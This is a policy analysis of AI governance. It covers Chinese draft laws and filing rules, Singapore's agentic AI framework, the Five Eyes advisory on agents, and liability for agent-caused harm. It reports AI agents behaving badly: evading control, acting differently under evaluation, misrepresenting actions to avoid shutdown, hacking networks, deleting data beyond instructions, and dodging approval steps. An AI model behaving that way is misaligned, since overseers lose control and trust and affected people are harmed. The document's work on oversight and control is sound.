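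The draft law would exempt AI research and free, open-source AI. Several of China's strongest developers release open-weight models, so the duties on alignment and critical AI could fail to apply to some of the country's most capable models. Courts would have to decide whether "open-source" includes a model whose developer publishes the weights but not the training data or code. The research exemption, like Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, leaves unclear whether the law covers an accident during testing.

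### Where the drafts resemble EU law

Both Chinese drafts and the AI Act set stricter rules for riskier AI, as Jason Zhou of Concordia AI also noted in DigiChina's discussion. The third type of critical AI is especially close to the EU's systemic-risk models, since both classifications depend on computing power, the size of the model and how widely people use it. Other shared features include fines tied to turnover, incident reports and, in the Model Law, a duty on foreign companies to appoint a local representative.

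The EU's rules for frontier models require no comparable permit and let the developer decide whether the risk is acceptable. An applicant for a Chinese permit would also have to put a Chinese citizen in charge, a condition that serves national control more than safety. The Model Law requires AI to follow "socialist core values" and bans content that calls for overthrowing the socialist system. EU law has no similar provisions. EU law also treats open models differently from the 2024 draft, because open-source developers must still meet the EU's systemic-risk duties.

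The later versions of the Model Law don't appear to be much tougher on frontier risk. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) kept the negative list, and Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) presents the additions in that version as support for innovation. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, again bases permits on the list and adds tax incentives for small companies and a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI. It also adds protection for whistleblowers, which could help officials learn about dangerous models inside companies.

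### The Zhejiang draft's rules for agents

The newest proposal, version 2.0 of Zhejiang University's own draft law, starts from agents. The university published it on 7 November 2026, and *PRC National People’s Congress Gathers Inputs for 2027 AI Law Draft* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a Cover News report describing it. The draft would require that users be able to set an agent's task, the scope and duration of its authority, and whether it may pass the work to another agent. The agent's authority could not exceed what the task needs, and users could suspend or withdraw that authority.

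Li Wenlong, who wrote the draft, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to compare the prices of two restaurants. The agent may not order or pay. If it needs more authority, it has to ask, and it may not widen its powers by reinterpreting the task or calling another tool.

That last rule would forbid the unrequested break-ins seen in recent incidents. But a law can't deter software, so the rule works only if it requires someone to build agents that stay within their limits.

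### Filing with the CAC

The strictest rules already in force are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. In practice, according to China Media Project, companies must file any model before they can legally launch it in China.

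A national standard in effect since November 2025 lists 31 main risks that companies have to check for. It also requires them to filter training data and have rules for the people who label it. Each company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering every language and type of content its service supports, and update it at least once a month.

The list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity and endangering national security. China Media Project examined sample questions partly written by an organisation that had a central role in drafting the standard. In these questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and even public art as a possible form of extremism. China Media Project also asked three Chinese models in English to recommend exchange programmes on Uyghur culture. Zhipu's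 and DeepSeek's models answered with statements about the government's good work. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes but also praised official ones. The test used only one question and the models are old, but the answers closely fit the sample questions.

Some of the 31 risks match international concerns. A question bank can reveal whether a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, so it gives some protection against misuse, but it is poorly suited to the other frontier risks. A model that can break into a hospital's network, given a computer and a few hours, could still answer all 2,000 questions acceptably because none of them gives it anything to attack. A model that recognises the test could also hide what it would do elsewhere.

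The Interim Measures don't apply to a model that a company keeps for its own staff, so they don't cover accidents during internal testing or the use of a model to speed up research on its successor.

Unlike regulators in Brussels and Sacramento, the CAC has an established checkpoint before release. It can make companies rewrite their test questions every month, so it could also require the largest developers to test for hacking, deception and help with biological weapons. It would need different experts and secure laboratories, but not a new approval process. Whether it adds these tests depends mainly on how important political leaders consider the risks.

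### The Cybersecurity Law and the emergency plan

The amended Cybersecurity Law put AI into a national statute on 1 January 2026. Article 20 commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, building computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision". DLA Piper calls it a general clause, and it does not require developers to test or report anything.

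The legal scholar Zou Xuegeng thinks Article 20 still matters because it puts into statute principles that had been scattered across regulations. Zou's article, translated by Cowhig (2026) in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law in Cybersecurity*, is mostly about fraud using faked faces and voices, on which the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion in September 2026. Regulators could also cite Article 20 as a basis for rules on frontier models. It does not directly address political content or catastrophic risk, but its wording is broad enough to support rules on either.

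The National Emergency Response Plan of 2025 comes closer to addressing severe risk, because it places AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. This suggests that officials can imagine AI causing harm on that scale. That year, President Xi Jinping also called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Emergency response in Chinese law includes prevention and preparation, so the plan could justify action before anyone is hurt.

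But the plan directs officials and doesn't require companies to run tests. If the Hangzhou model got into the hospital's network, local authorities could use the plan to coordinate the response. The Cybersecurity Law's older provisions would require the operators of the affected networks to deal with the breach and report it. No binding rule specific to AI would have required the developer to find out beforehand whether its model could do this.

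### The Qiushi essay

The Chinese Communist Party's language about loss of control became much stronger in November 2026, when its theoretical journal, Qiushi, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating pace, and says this could endanger humanity's survival.

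Two months earlier, TC260 had described models that evade control, and The Straits Times reported in September that warnings from Anthropic researchers about human extinction were attracting attention in China. The statement in Qiushi differs in its audience, because party officials learn from Qiushi which ideas the leadership takes seriously, whereas TC260, a cybersecurity committee, writes for engineers and regulators. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment knows of no stronger statement about existential risk in a Chinese outlet of such authority, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

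Sheehan was commenting on the language, not predicting what the AI law will contain. The essay is about global governance, so it may be a better guide to China's diplomacy than to its next statute. Still, it makes it easier for officials to argue for frontier-risk duties without seeming to oppose development. Wang's briefing in the same month is a modest reason to expect at least one such duty, on reporting incidents. A requirement to test models before internal use would be a much clearer sign, because it would restrict Chinese developers at a stage that the CAC's filing rules don't cover.

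## Guides for organisations that use agents: Singapore and the Five Eyes

Laws on frontier models give little help to a hospital deciding what its new AI agent may do. Two guides from 2026 address that decision. Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a press release from its digital ministry, MDDI. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes published a joint advisory on 1 May. The law firm A&O Shearman summarises it in *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026).

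The two guides recommend many of the same controls. But Singapore's guide is meant to help organisations adopt agents with confidence, while the Five Eyes agencies advise using them only for low-risk tasks.

### What Singapore counts as an agent

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, currently in version 1.5 (2026). IMDA regulates telecoms and media and promotes the country's digital industry. It acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent, but says agents usually have some independence in planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a goal that a user sets. The framework focuses on agents built on generative AI models.

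IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its "autonomy", which is how freely it decides what to do. An organisation can adjust the two separately. For example, it might let an agent search every file without asking but not change any, or let it edit files only after a person approves each edit.

### The four dimensions of the framework

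The framework's four dimensions are to assess and limit the risks in advance, make people accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly.

Under the first, an organisation estimates how much harm a mistake could do and how likely one is. The harm depends partly on whether the agent can access sensitive data and whether anyone can undo its actions. Mistakes are more likely when the agent has more autonomy, does harder tasks or is exposed to untrusted sources such as the open web. IMDA gives the example of Dayos, a Singapore company that sorted its internal IT requests by risk. Its agent handles the 60% of requests in the lowest tier without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault, but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos put password resets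 in the lowest tier, which is questionable because criminals often get into companies by tricking a help desk into resetting a password.

The organisation should then give the agent only the tools and data its task needs. IMDA prefers fixed barriers over written instructions, so if an agent must not use a payment tool, the software should make that tool unavailable to it. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to whoever is responsible for it, and users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

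Accountability starts with dividing responsibilities among managers, product teams, security staff, users and outside suppliers. The organisation also has to decide where a person must approve an action. China's policy on agents sorts decisions into three classes but doesn't specify which decisions belong in each. IMDA, by contrast, suggests approval checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, for irreversible actions such as deleting data, sending communications or making payments, and for unusual behaviour. Users may add their own checkpoints, such as for purchases above a certain sum.

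The technical controls include testing before deployment. Testers should check whether the agent completes its task, follows company procedure, uses the right tools with the right inputs and handles errors. They should examine every step as well as the result, and repeat the tests because an agent may respond differently to the same input. In a trial by Google and Singapore's government, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application didn't need. Its written reasoning sometimes included the assumption that it had to pass on everything it had received. Such logs help testers find faults, but IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

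After testing, the organisation should introduce the agent gradually and keep monitoring it. The organisation can review minor alerts on a schedule, but a serious alert should pause the agent until a person has looked at it. Singapore's government technology agency at first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for use on low-risk systems, and blocked connections to outside tools while it built central logging.

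The last dimension concerns the people who deal with agents. An organisation should tell them at the start that they are dealing with an agent, what it is authorised to do, how it uses their data, and whom to contact if something goes wrong. Employees who work with agents also need training, partly so that they can still do the work themselves when the agent fails.

### What version 1.5 changed

IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The new version has the same four dimensions but also covers risks that arise when several agents interact. For example, a customer-service agent might offer refunds that a revenue-protection agent blocks. Pricing agents at competing firms could settle on higher prices without any instruction to collude.

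The revision also added the comparison of fixed barriers with prompts, ways to detect careless approvals, and advice on reviewing changes. Under that advice, replacing the model behind an agent can trigger a full review. Most of the other additions are case studies. One advises against using the standard form of OpenClaw on systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. This open-source agent had also worried Chinese officials.

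Singapore has since added practical help with testing. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that a starter kit released on 14 October checks which tools an agent uses, what data it accesses and what decisions it makes. IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms on the same day, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). Accreditation could be more useful than the kit for a small company, which can't easily judge how good a tester is.

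### The Five Eyes advisory

Six agencies from the Five Eyes countries wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They group the risks under five headings.

| Risk | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker uses its identity | An attacker takes over a minor tool and gains a purchasing agent's power to approve payments |
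| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only at start-up, or separates agents poorly | An agent keeps using an old permission after an attacker has compromised an add-on |
| Behaviour | An agent misreads its goal, takes a harmful shortcut or deceives people | An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a fact and the next accepts it |
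| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Several agents handle a payment, and the logs don't show which one made the mistake |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners include among behavioural risks some that also concern frontier regulators. An agent may act differently during an evaluation, misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, or conceal a security flaw it has found. An organisation that relied on the agent's own account could miss such behaviour, so the agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare the agent's reports with system logs.

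The other controls are mostly established security practice adapted to agents. Each agent gets its own cryptographic identity and short-lived credentials, which NIST's agent initiative is also studying. The system checks permission at every request, and the agent can't edit its logs or change its own privileges. An agent that is uncertain should stop and ask a person. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August the NCSC, the British co-author, repeated the call for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls.

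The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are much more cautious than IMDA about whether to use an agent. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise organisations to consider using a simpler tool or dropping the task before they buy an agent. Until standards mature, they recommend putting containment and the ability to reverse actions ahead of efficiency.

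The advisory nevertheless recommends that high-stakes actions require the agreement of several agents as well as a person's approval. An organisation that used agents only for low-risk tasks would rarely need this advice. But the agencies note that organisations already use agents in critical infrastructure and defence, so they presumably expect many readers to use agents for riskier tasks than they recommend.

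### A hospital's scheduling agent

A hospital might want an agent to rearrange outpatient appointments when a doctor is ill by searching the diary, moving each patient to a free slot and sending a message with the new time. Both guides discuss similar cases, though not this exact one. IMDA treats rescheduling a meeting as easy to reverse and an email to an outsider as hard to reverse, and warns that wrong medical appointments may affect a patient's health. The Australian Signals Directorate's examples of excessive permissions are a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

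Under Singapore's framework, the hospital could probably go ahead with suitable limits. On a strict reading of the Five Eyes advisory, it shouldn't give the agent access to the ordinary diary, because an entry for the cancer clinic reveals a lot about a patient. It could instead use conventional booking software, or narrow the task until the risk is low. For instance, the agent could work only for a clinic that does routine hearing tests, and see only appointment numbers, appointment lengths and free slots. The booking system would then look up the patient and send a standard text.

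Applied to this hospital, the general advice in the two guides leads to roughly these permissions:

| Permission | Singapore's framework | Five Eyes advisory |
|---|---|---|
| See the diary | Only for the clinics the agent serves | Only for low-risk clinics, without patients' names |
| Read medical notes | Withheld, because the task doesn't need them | Withheld, because they are sensitive |
| Move a routine appointment | Allowed within fixed rules | Allowed after a small trial |
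| Move an urgent appointment | A person approves | Withheld; staff do it themselves |
| Message a patient | A person approves | Withheld; the booking system sends a standard text, and a person approves anything else |
| Delete a record | A person approves | A person approves |
| Widen its own access | Only through a set escalation procedure | Withheld |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when the agent needs approval. If an agent manages a doctor's diary, for example, the doctor should mark urgent appointments beforehand. An agent that judged urgency itself could avoid the approval step by misclassifying a patient.

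The hospital should also be careful about calling a move reversible. If the agent shifts a heart patient's appointment from Tuesday to a date two months later, a clerk can correct this on Monday, but by Wednesday the patient has missed the original appointment. A daily check of all moves, made before the next morning's clinics open, would catch most such errors in time.

An agent that can't read the medical notes can't leak them if a reply to the hospital's message contains a prompt injection. Singapore also advises organisations to inform users, so the message should say that an AI agent arranged the new time and give a staff member's phone number.

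### When people stop checking

Approval works only if the person giving it pays attention. If the hospital moves 300 appointments a day and a clerk takes 20 seconds to check each message, the work takes 100 minutes. Clicking "approve" without reading takes perhaps ten. If the agent makes one mistake in a thousand messages, a clerk who approves them all is right 999 times and has little reason to slow down. The approval step then gives the hospital almost no protection, and the hospital may even give the agent more power because it believes somebody is checking.

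IMDA warns that people who review an agent's actions may approve them without proper checks, because of alert fatigue and automation bias (the tendency to trust an automated system too much). It advises organisations to require approval only for significant actions, and to keep requests short and clear about the risk. For high-risk actions, organisations can require reviewers to write down a reason before they approve or reject. IMDA also advises tracking how long reviewers take and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes, since very quick answers and few rejections may mean that they are approving automatically.

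However, few rejections may mean that the agent makes few mistakes. The hospital could test the clerk by adding deliberately wrong requests, such as an appointment on a public holiday, and counting how many they catch.

Other Singaporean advice is to ask people for approval less often. The Chinese company Tencent, one of IMDA's case studies, lets its coding agent read files freely and requires approval before it edits them, but one approval lasts for the whole session. The agent must ask again if a command looks suspicious, even if the user has approved similar ones. Users therefore have far fewer requests to approve, but the method depends on the software recognising dangerous commands. For financial agents, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and industry partners propose checkpoints that verify and record each action before it happens, because agents can act faster than people can practically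 oversee. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that companies have tested these checkpoints in payments and other services.

In the Five Eyes advisory, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that agents can outpace human monitoring, but they don't name approval fatigue. They address it mostly indirectly, by reducing how many actions people must approve. They recommend fewer approvals for low-risk tasks, and human approval only where an error would be serious or hard to reverse. A second agent can check new tasks against policy, and several agents can approve actions of moderate importance. The agencies also recommend testing whether an agent can get around human review, but not whether the reviewers are still paying attention.

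Singapore's approach is better for an organisation that already depends on approvals, because it can show when those approvals have stopped working. But the Five Eyes' limit on tasks is the safer starting point, since an error the clerk misses does much less harm at a hearing-test clinic than in cardiology. The best solution for the hospital is probably to have a person approve the standard text once, let ordinary software fill in the date, and send the clerk only the exceptions, since ten a day are few enough to read.

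### Voluntary advice, mainly for deployers

Neither guide is binding. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations are still legally accountable for what their agents do. In May, a member of parliament asked what would turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, and MDDI (2026) replied that the framework sets out guidance. In a later reply on sensitive uses such as health care, the ministry said it will consider how organisations use the technology, what harm may arise and how well existing measures work, but none of these factors is a fixed trigger for regulation.

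The question became more pressing when an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national health database, the first known case of AI hacking a government network. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) reports that a Singaporean minister told parliament on 7 October that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents, and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them. A month later, the government was still developing safeguards and standards with industry and other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

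Both guides are mainly for organisations that use agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise companies that build and sell agents, for example to test them in sandboxes and probe for unexpected abilities. A frontier developer could usefully apply this advice to its own experiments. But neither guide sets conditions for training or internally testing a frontier model, or recommends that developers report an escape. The guides therefore don't cover severe risks that arise inside a developer's own laboratory, as in the Hugging Face attack.

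The hospital could follow both guides in full and still lose patients' records to an attack by someone else's agent. It needs ordinary cybersecurity to protect against this. The leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies addressed that subject in June, in a separate call to prepare for threats from frontier AI (NCSC NZ, *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*).

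## Liability when an AI agent causes harm

The guides from Singapore and the Five Eyes help organisations prevent an agent's mistakes. If an agent still causes harm, liability law determines who has to compensate the victim.

Suppose a wedding photographer keeps four years of pictures, her client list and a folder of family photographs with a small online storage company. A technician there asks an AI agent why the nightly backups are slow. The agent traces the problem to the photographer's archive and deletes it, along with the backup copies, without being told to delete anything. A similar accident happened in July 2025, when a coding agent from the American company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on all changes.

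The agent can't pay damages, since it has no money and isn't a legal person. The four parties that could be liable are the model's developer, the software firm that built the agent on that model, the storage company that deployed it, and the technician who used it. An employer is usually liable for its staff's mistakes at work, so a claim over the technician's conduct would in practice be a claim against the storage company.

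### Fault and strict liability

The photographer's simplest claim is for breach of contract. But her only contract is with the storage company, and its terms may limit compensation to a few months' fees. She needs tort law to claim against the software firm and the developer. Tort law can make people pay for harm even if they have no contract with the victim.

Under fault-based liability, the photographer has to prove that a defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused her loss. The storage company may have given the agent full administrator rights, kept the backups where the agent could reach them, and required no approval before a deletion. The developer's own tests may have shown that the model sometimes deletes files to finish a task. Failing to warn customers about this could also be careless, but she would first have to find out about the tests.

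Under strict liability, a defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. The most common form is product liability, which still requires proof that the product was defective. Chinese law also has presumed fault, a form between fault-based and strict liability, in which the defendant must prove that it was careful.

### The Chinese court's opinion

China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance for judges, the *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law*, on 7 September 2026. Nine of its 24 articles cover torts. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, describes it as a judicial policy document rather than a statute or formal judicial interpretation. It therefore creates no new law, but Zhao expects it to carry significant practical authority.

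Under Article 3, liability for harm involving AI depends on ordinary fault unless a statute provides for presumed fault or strict liability. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute for AI and law at Tsinghua University, defended this choice in an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, arguing that developers would lose their enthusiasm for innovation if they had to pay when they had done nothing wrong.

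To decide whether someone was at fault, judges are to weigh the setting in which people used the AI, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how large and widespread the risks were. They are also to consider what the developer and provider did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. A user's fault depends on how well they could foresee and control the harm.

The court doesn't specify whether greater autonomy makes a developer more or less responsible. It seems fairer to expect more from the companies that designed the agent, because autonomy leaves the user with less chance to step in, though a developer could argue that it can't foresee everything a highly autonomous agent will do. The other factors also support expecting more from the developer. The technician asked a question and had no reason to expect a deletion, while the software firm could easily have made the agent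 ask before deleting anything.

The rules on cars show how responsibility can shift as a machine takes over more of a task. In February the same court confirmed in a criminal case that a person who switches on driver assistance is still the driver. Under the September opinion, if a car defect and a driver's mistake together cause an accident, the victim can claim from both the driver and the car's maker or seller, National Business Daily reports. A bill sent to the legislature in August would make the manufacturer or importer of a self-driving car responsible for traffic offences committed while the system is driving. No such bill exists for software agents, but the storage company and the software firm could similarly share the photographer's loss.

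Robots are likely to come under stricter rules than chatbots. The legal scholar Sun Haoliang explains in *规则转译* (2026) that the court applies product liability to AI products with a physical form, such as self-driving cars. Under China's Civil Code, the maker of a defective product is liable even if it was careful. To assess defects, judges consider the product's nature and purpose, its ability to learn and how much control the user has. A warehouse robot that knocks a shelf onto a worker would presumably be covered by these rules.

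Sun distinguishes such products from generative AI, which mainly produces digital information and doesn't directly injure anyone. The distinction works well for chatbots but less well for agents. If a robot burned the photographer's prints, she would have to prove a defect, but if an agent deleted the only copies of the same pictures, she would probably have to prove fault, even though the loss is just as permanent.

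The court's most specific rule for generative AI won't help the photographer either. Under Article 7, a provider whose service generates content that violates someone's reputation or privacy is liable if it doesn't act promptly after the victim notifies it. People's Court Daily, the court's newspaper, reports that judges may also hold a provider liable without notice if it ignores an obvious violation by a user. Notice is useful when a chatbot keeps repeating a false accusation, but the photographer could only give notice after the agent had deleted her archive.

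A Hangzhou case decided before the opinion shows how hard it can be to prove fault. A chatbot gave a user false information about a university campus, insisted that it was right, and promised to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. The user sued for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026 and neither side appealed, according to the lawyer Liang, who describes the court's approach as fault-based. The court also held that an AI system can't make a legally binding promise, and that this promise didn't count as the chatbot company's own. If the storage company's agent offered the photographer 100,000 yuan, the message alone might not bind the company. A court could reasonably decide differently if the company had authorised the agent to settle complaints.

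In China, the storage company would probably have to pay if the photographer could prove that the company gave the agent too much access or kept no separate backup. The software firm might have to contribute because it left out an approval step, particularly since Chinese policy on agents reserves the final decision for users. The developer would be harder to hold liable, because the photographer would have to show that it could have prevented the deletion with reasonable effort, and most of the evidence is on the developer's servers. The opinion instructs judges to guide the parties in producing evidence and to use technical experts, which should help her.

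If the model is open, the developer may have a further defence. According to People's Court Daily, a court may find a supplier of free, open-source code modules not liable if the supplier has disclosed their functions and safety risks. This rule appears in the opinion's section on intellectual property, so it isn't clear that it applies to deleted files, or to model weights at all. Shen justifies the rule by arguing that the supplier earns nothing and can't control what others build. That is persuasive for a volunteer who writes a small program, but less so for a large company that gives away a model to win customers for its paid services.

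### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European law gives the photographer a strict-liability claim, but only for some of her files. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Older products are still governed by the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

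The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. The directive's recitals, which explain how to read it, add that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm this behaviour causes. The software firm therefore can't argue in its defence that nobody programmed the agent to delete the archive.

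The directive also lets the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs and test results, once the photographer has presented a plausible claim. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. When a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the photographer may need to show only that a defect was likely. The defendant may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

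However, the directive does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes, so the photographer could claim for her family photographs but not for the client list or the wedding pictures. She would get little or nothing for family photographs that she could restore for free from a copy at home. The rule for physical property is more generous and excludes only things used exclusively for work. If the agent had destroyed a camera that she used both at weddings and on holiday, she could have claimed for it. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company cannot.

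The software firm would probably have to pay for the family photographs because it is the agent's manufacturer. The model is a component of the agent, so its developer would also be liable if the defect were in the model. In that case, the photographer could demand the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the cost. Neither could use contract terms to exclude its liability to her. The storage company would count as a manufacturer only if it had substantially modified the agent.

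A developer could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Individual EU countries may exclude this defence, and it would be hard to use after the many agent incidents of 2025 and 2026. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a firm that builds such software into a commercial agent is liable for the result.

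For her business files, the photographer has to rely on her contract or on national fault rules. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, was meant to make fault claims easier by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's carelessness had led to the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

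The loss of the proposal matters less in this case than it might seem. The proposed right to obtain evidence applied only to high-risk systems, and an agent that manages backups is probably not one. For other systems, the presumption would have applied only if the judge considered it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the connection. The photographer knows that the agent deleted her files, but she needs to prove that somebody was careless, and the proposal would generally have left that to her.

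### American tort law and the autonomy defence

The United States has no nationwide tort standard for AI, as Zhao points out, so state courts apply existing doctrines case by case. These doctrines can cover software design. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta negligent in designing Instagram and liable for harm to a young user.

To win a negligence case, the photographer has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her loss. If the storage company is in California, it can't defend itself by arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Since 1 January 2026, a state law, Assembly Bill 316, has barred that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system.

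The law preserves all other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so it doesn't create strict liability. The developer may not argue in its defence that the model deleted the archive autonomously, but it may present evidence that no reasonable developer would have expected the deletion. These arguments are similar, and a skilled lawyer will try to present the forbidden one as the permitted one. Courts will have to decide how much evidence of the agent's autonomy a defendant may use to show that the harm was unforeseeable.

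The rule is still useful because it covers every company in the chain. Without it, each defendant could blame a machine that nobody can sue. Now a defendant can shift blame only to a person or a company. The storage company might blame the photographer herself for not keeping her own copies, and a jury could then reduce her compensation.

A greater obstacle is the economic loss rule. American tort law often doesn't compensate financial losses that occur without injury or property damage, partly on the theory that businesses should deal with such risks in their contracts. Courts have disagreed about whether lost data count as damaged property. Strict product liability is also uncertain because it depends on whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product-liability claim over a chatbot made by Character.AI to proceed, but other courts don't have to follow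 that decision.

In California, the photographer would therefore most likely recover from the storage company, under her contract or for negligence. To recover from the developer, she would have to prove that it was careless in its design or warnings and overcome the economic loss rule.

### Data protection and agents in testing

Data-protection law, by contrast, concerns people's information rather than the product that damaged it. It has no general exemption for tests, so if an experimental agent reads or deletes real people's records, the company running the test may be held responsible even if it never sells the model. This is an advantage over the EU's AI Act, whose application to models still in testing is disputed. The UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data-protection law, made enquiries into the testing of AI agents in October 2026, though an enquiry isn't a finding that anyone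 broke the law.

The photographer's archive contains personal data, such as her clients' addresses and recognisable pictures of their guests. Under the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), accidentally destroying such data can be a personal data breach. The photographer is the controller because she decides why and how to use the data, and the storage company is her processor because it handles the data on her behalf. Both must take suitable security measures, which can include being able to restore lost data promptly.

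The storage company must tell the photographer about the breach without undue delay, and she then has 72 hours to report it to the Commissioner unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A bride whose only wedding pictures have disappeared could demand compensation from both the photographer and the storage company, but she would have to prove that they broke data-protection law and that she suffered financial loss or distress as a result. A company that broke the law can avoid paying only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

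The storage company would probably pay the bride in the end, since it let the agent reach both the archive and the backups. The photographer's lost income is harder to recover under data protection law, which mainly protects the people the data describe. For the most serious breaches, the Commissioner can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the victims don't receive that money.

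The developer may have no responsibility for the archive if the storage company runs the model on its own computers. If the agent sends files to the developer's servers, the developer may be a processor too. The developer's legal risk is greatest when it runs the agent itself in a test, because it then decides the agent's purpose and may well be the controller of any personal data the agent collects. Even then, the UK GDPR might not apply to a foreign developer that has no British office and neither offers services to people in Britain nor monitors them.

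### Should developers pay more?

In each of these places the photographer would probably get some money, but seldom from the company that trained the model.

| Law | Who would probably pay | What a claim against the model's developer requires |
|---|---|---|
| China | Storage company, if careless | Proof that the developer was at fault |
| EU directive | Software firm, for the family photographs only | Proof or a presumption that the model was defective |
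| California | Storage company | Proof of carelessness, and a way around the economic loss rule |
| UK data protection | Storage company, to the people in the pictures | Proof that the developer handled the data and broke the law |

Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remain in liability for agents, especially for model developers. The photographer's case supports this view. The developer knows the most about the model's tendencies, and by correcting a harmful one it can protect every company that uses the model. If it rarely has to pay for deleted archives, it has less financial reason to look for the tendencies that cause the deletions. Meanwhile, a storage company with ten employees can go bankrupt after a single incident, leaving its customers without compensation.

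On a more optimistic view, the law of agency and good software design already solve much of the problem. In agency law, an employer or other principal answers for what its agents do with its authority. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a leading American summary of this law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as legal agents. But the result is similar, because users can't disown an action they enabled their tool to take. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal applied much the same logic when it held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares, even though the airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

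Software design can prevent disputes over liability. If a storage company keeps files deleted by its AI agent for 30 days in a folder the agent can't empty, a photographer whose files are deleted by mistake loses an afternoon instead of four years of work. This requires little more than extra disk space. Making the storage company pay for such losses gives it a good reason to take precautions, and only the company knows which of its files are irreplaceable. If the agent's developer had to pay for every deletion, some deployers would be less careful with permissions.

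This argument is strong for the storage company, and agency law helps the photographer hold that company responsible. Neither determines whether the company, as deployer, can recover the money from a developer that knew of the danger and didn't disclose it. In theory their contract settles this, but a small customer usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, which may exclude nearly all liability. Good design also depends on the model staying within its limits, since a 30-day folder offers no protection against an agent that can hack the server.

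When an agent escapes during a developer's own tests, as in the Hugging Face attack, one company is the developer, deployer and user, so there is nobody else in the chain to blame. The victim may still have to prove that the developer was careless. Incident reports filed under frontier-model laws could contain useful evidence, but California's are not public.

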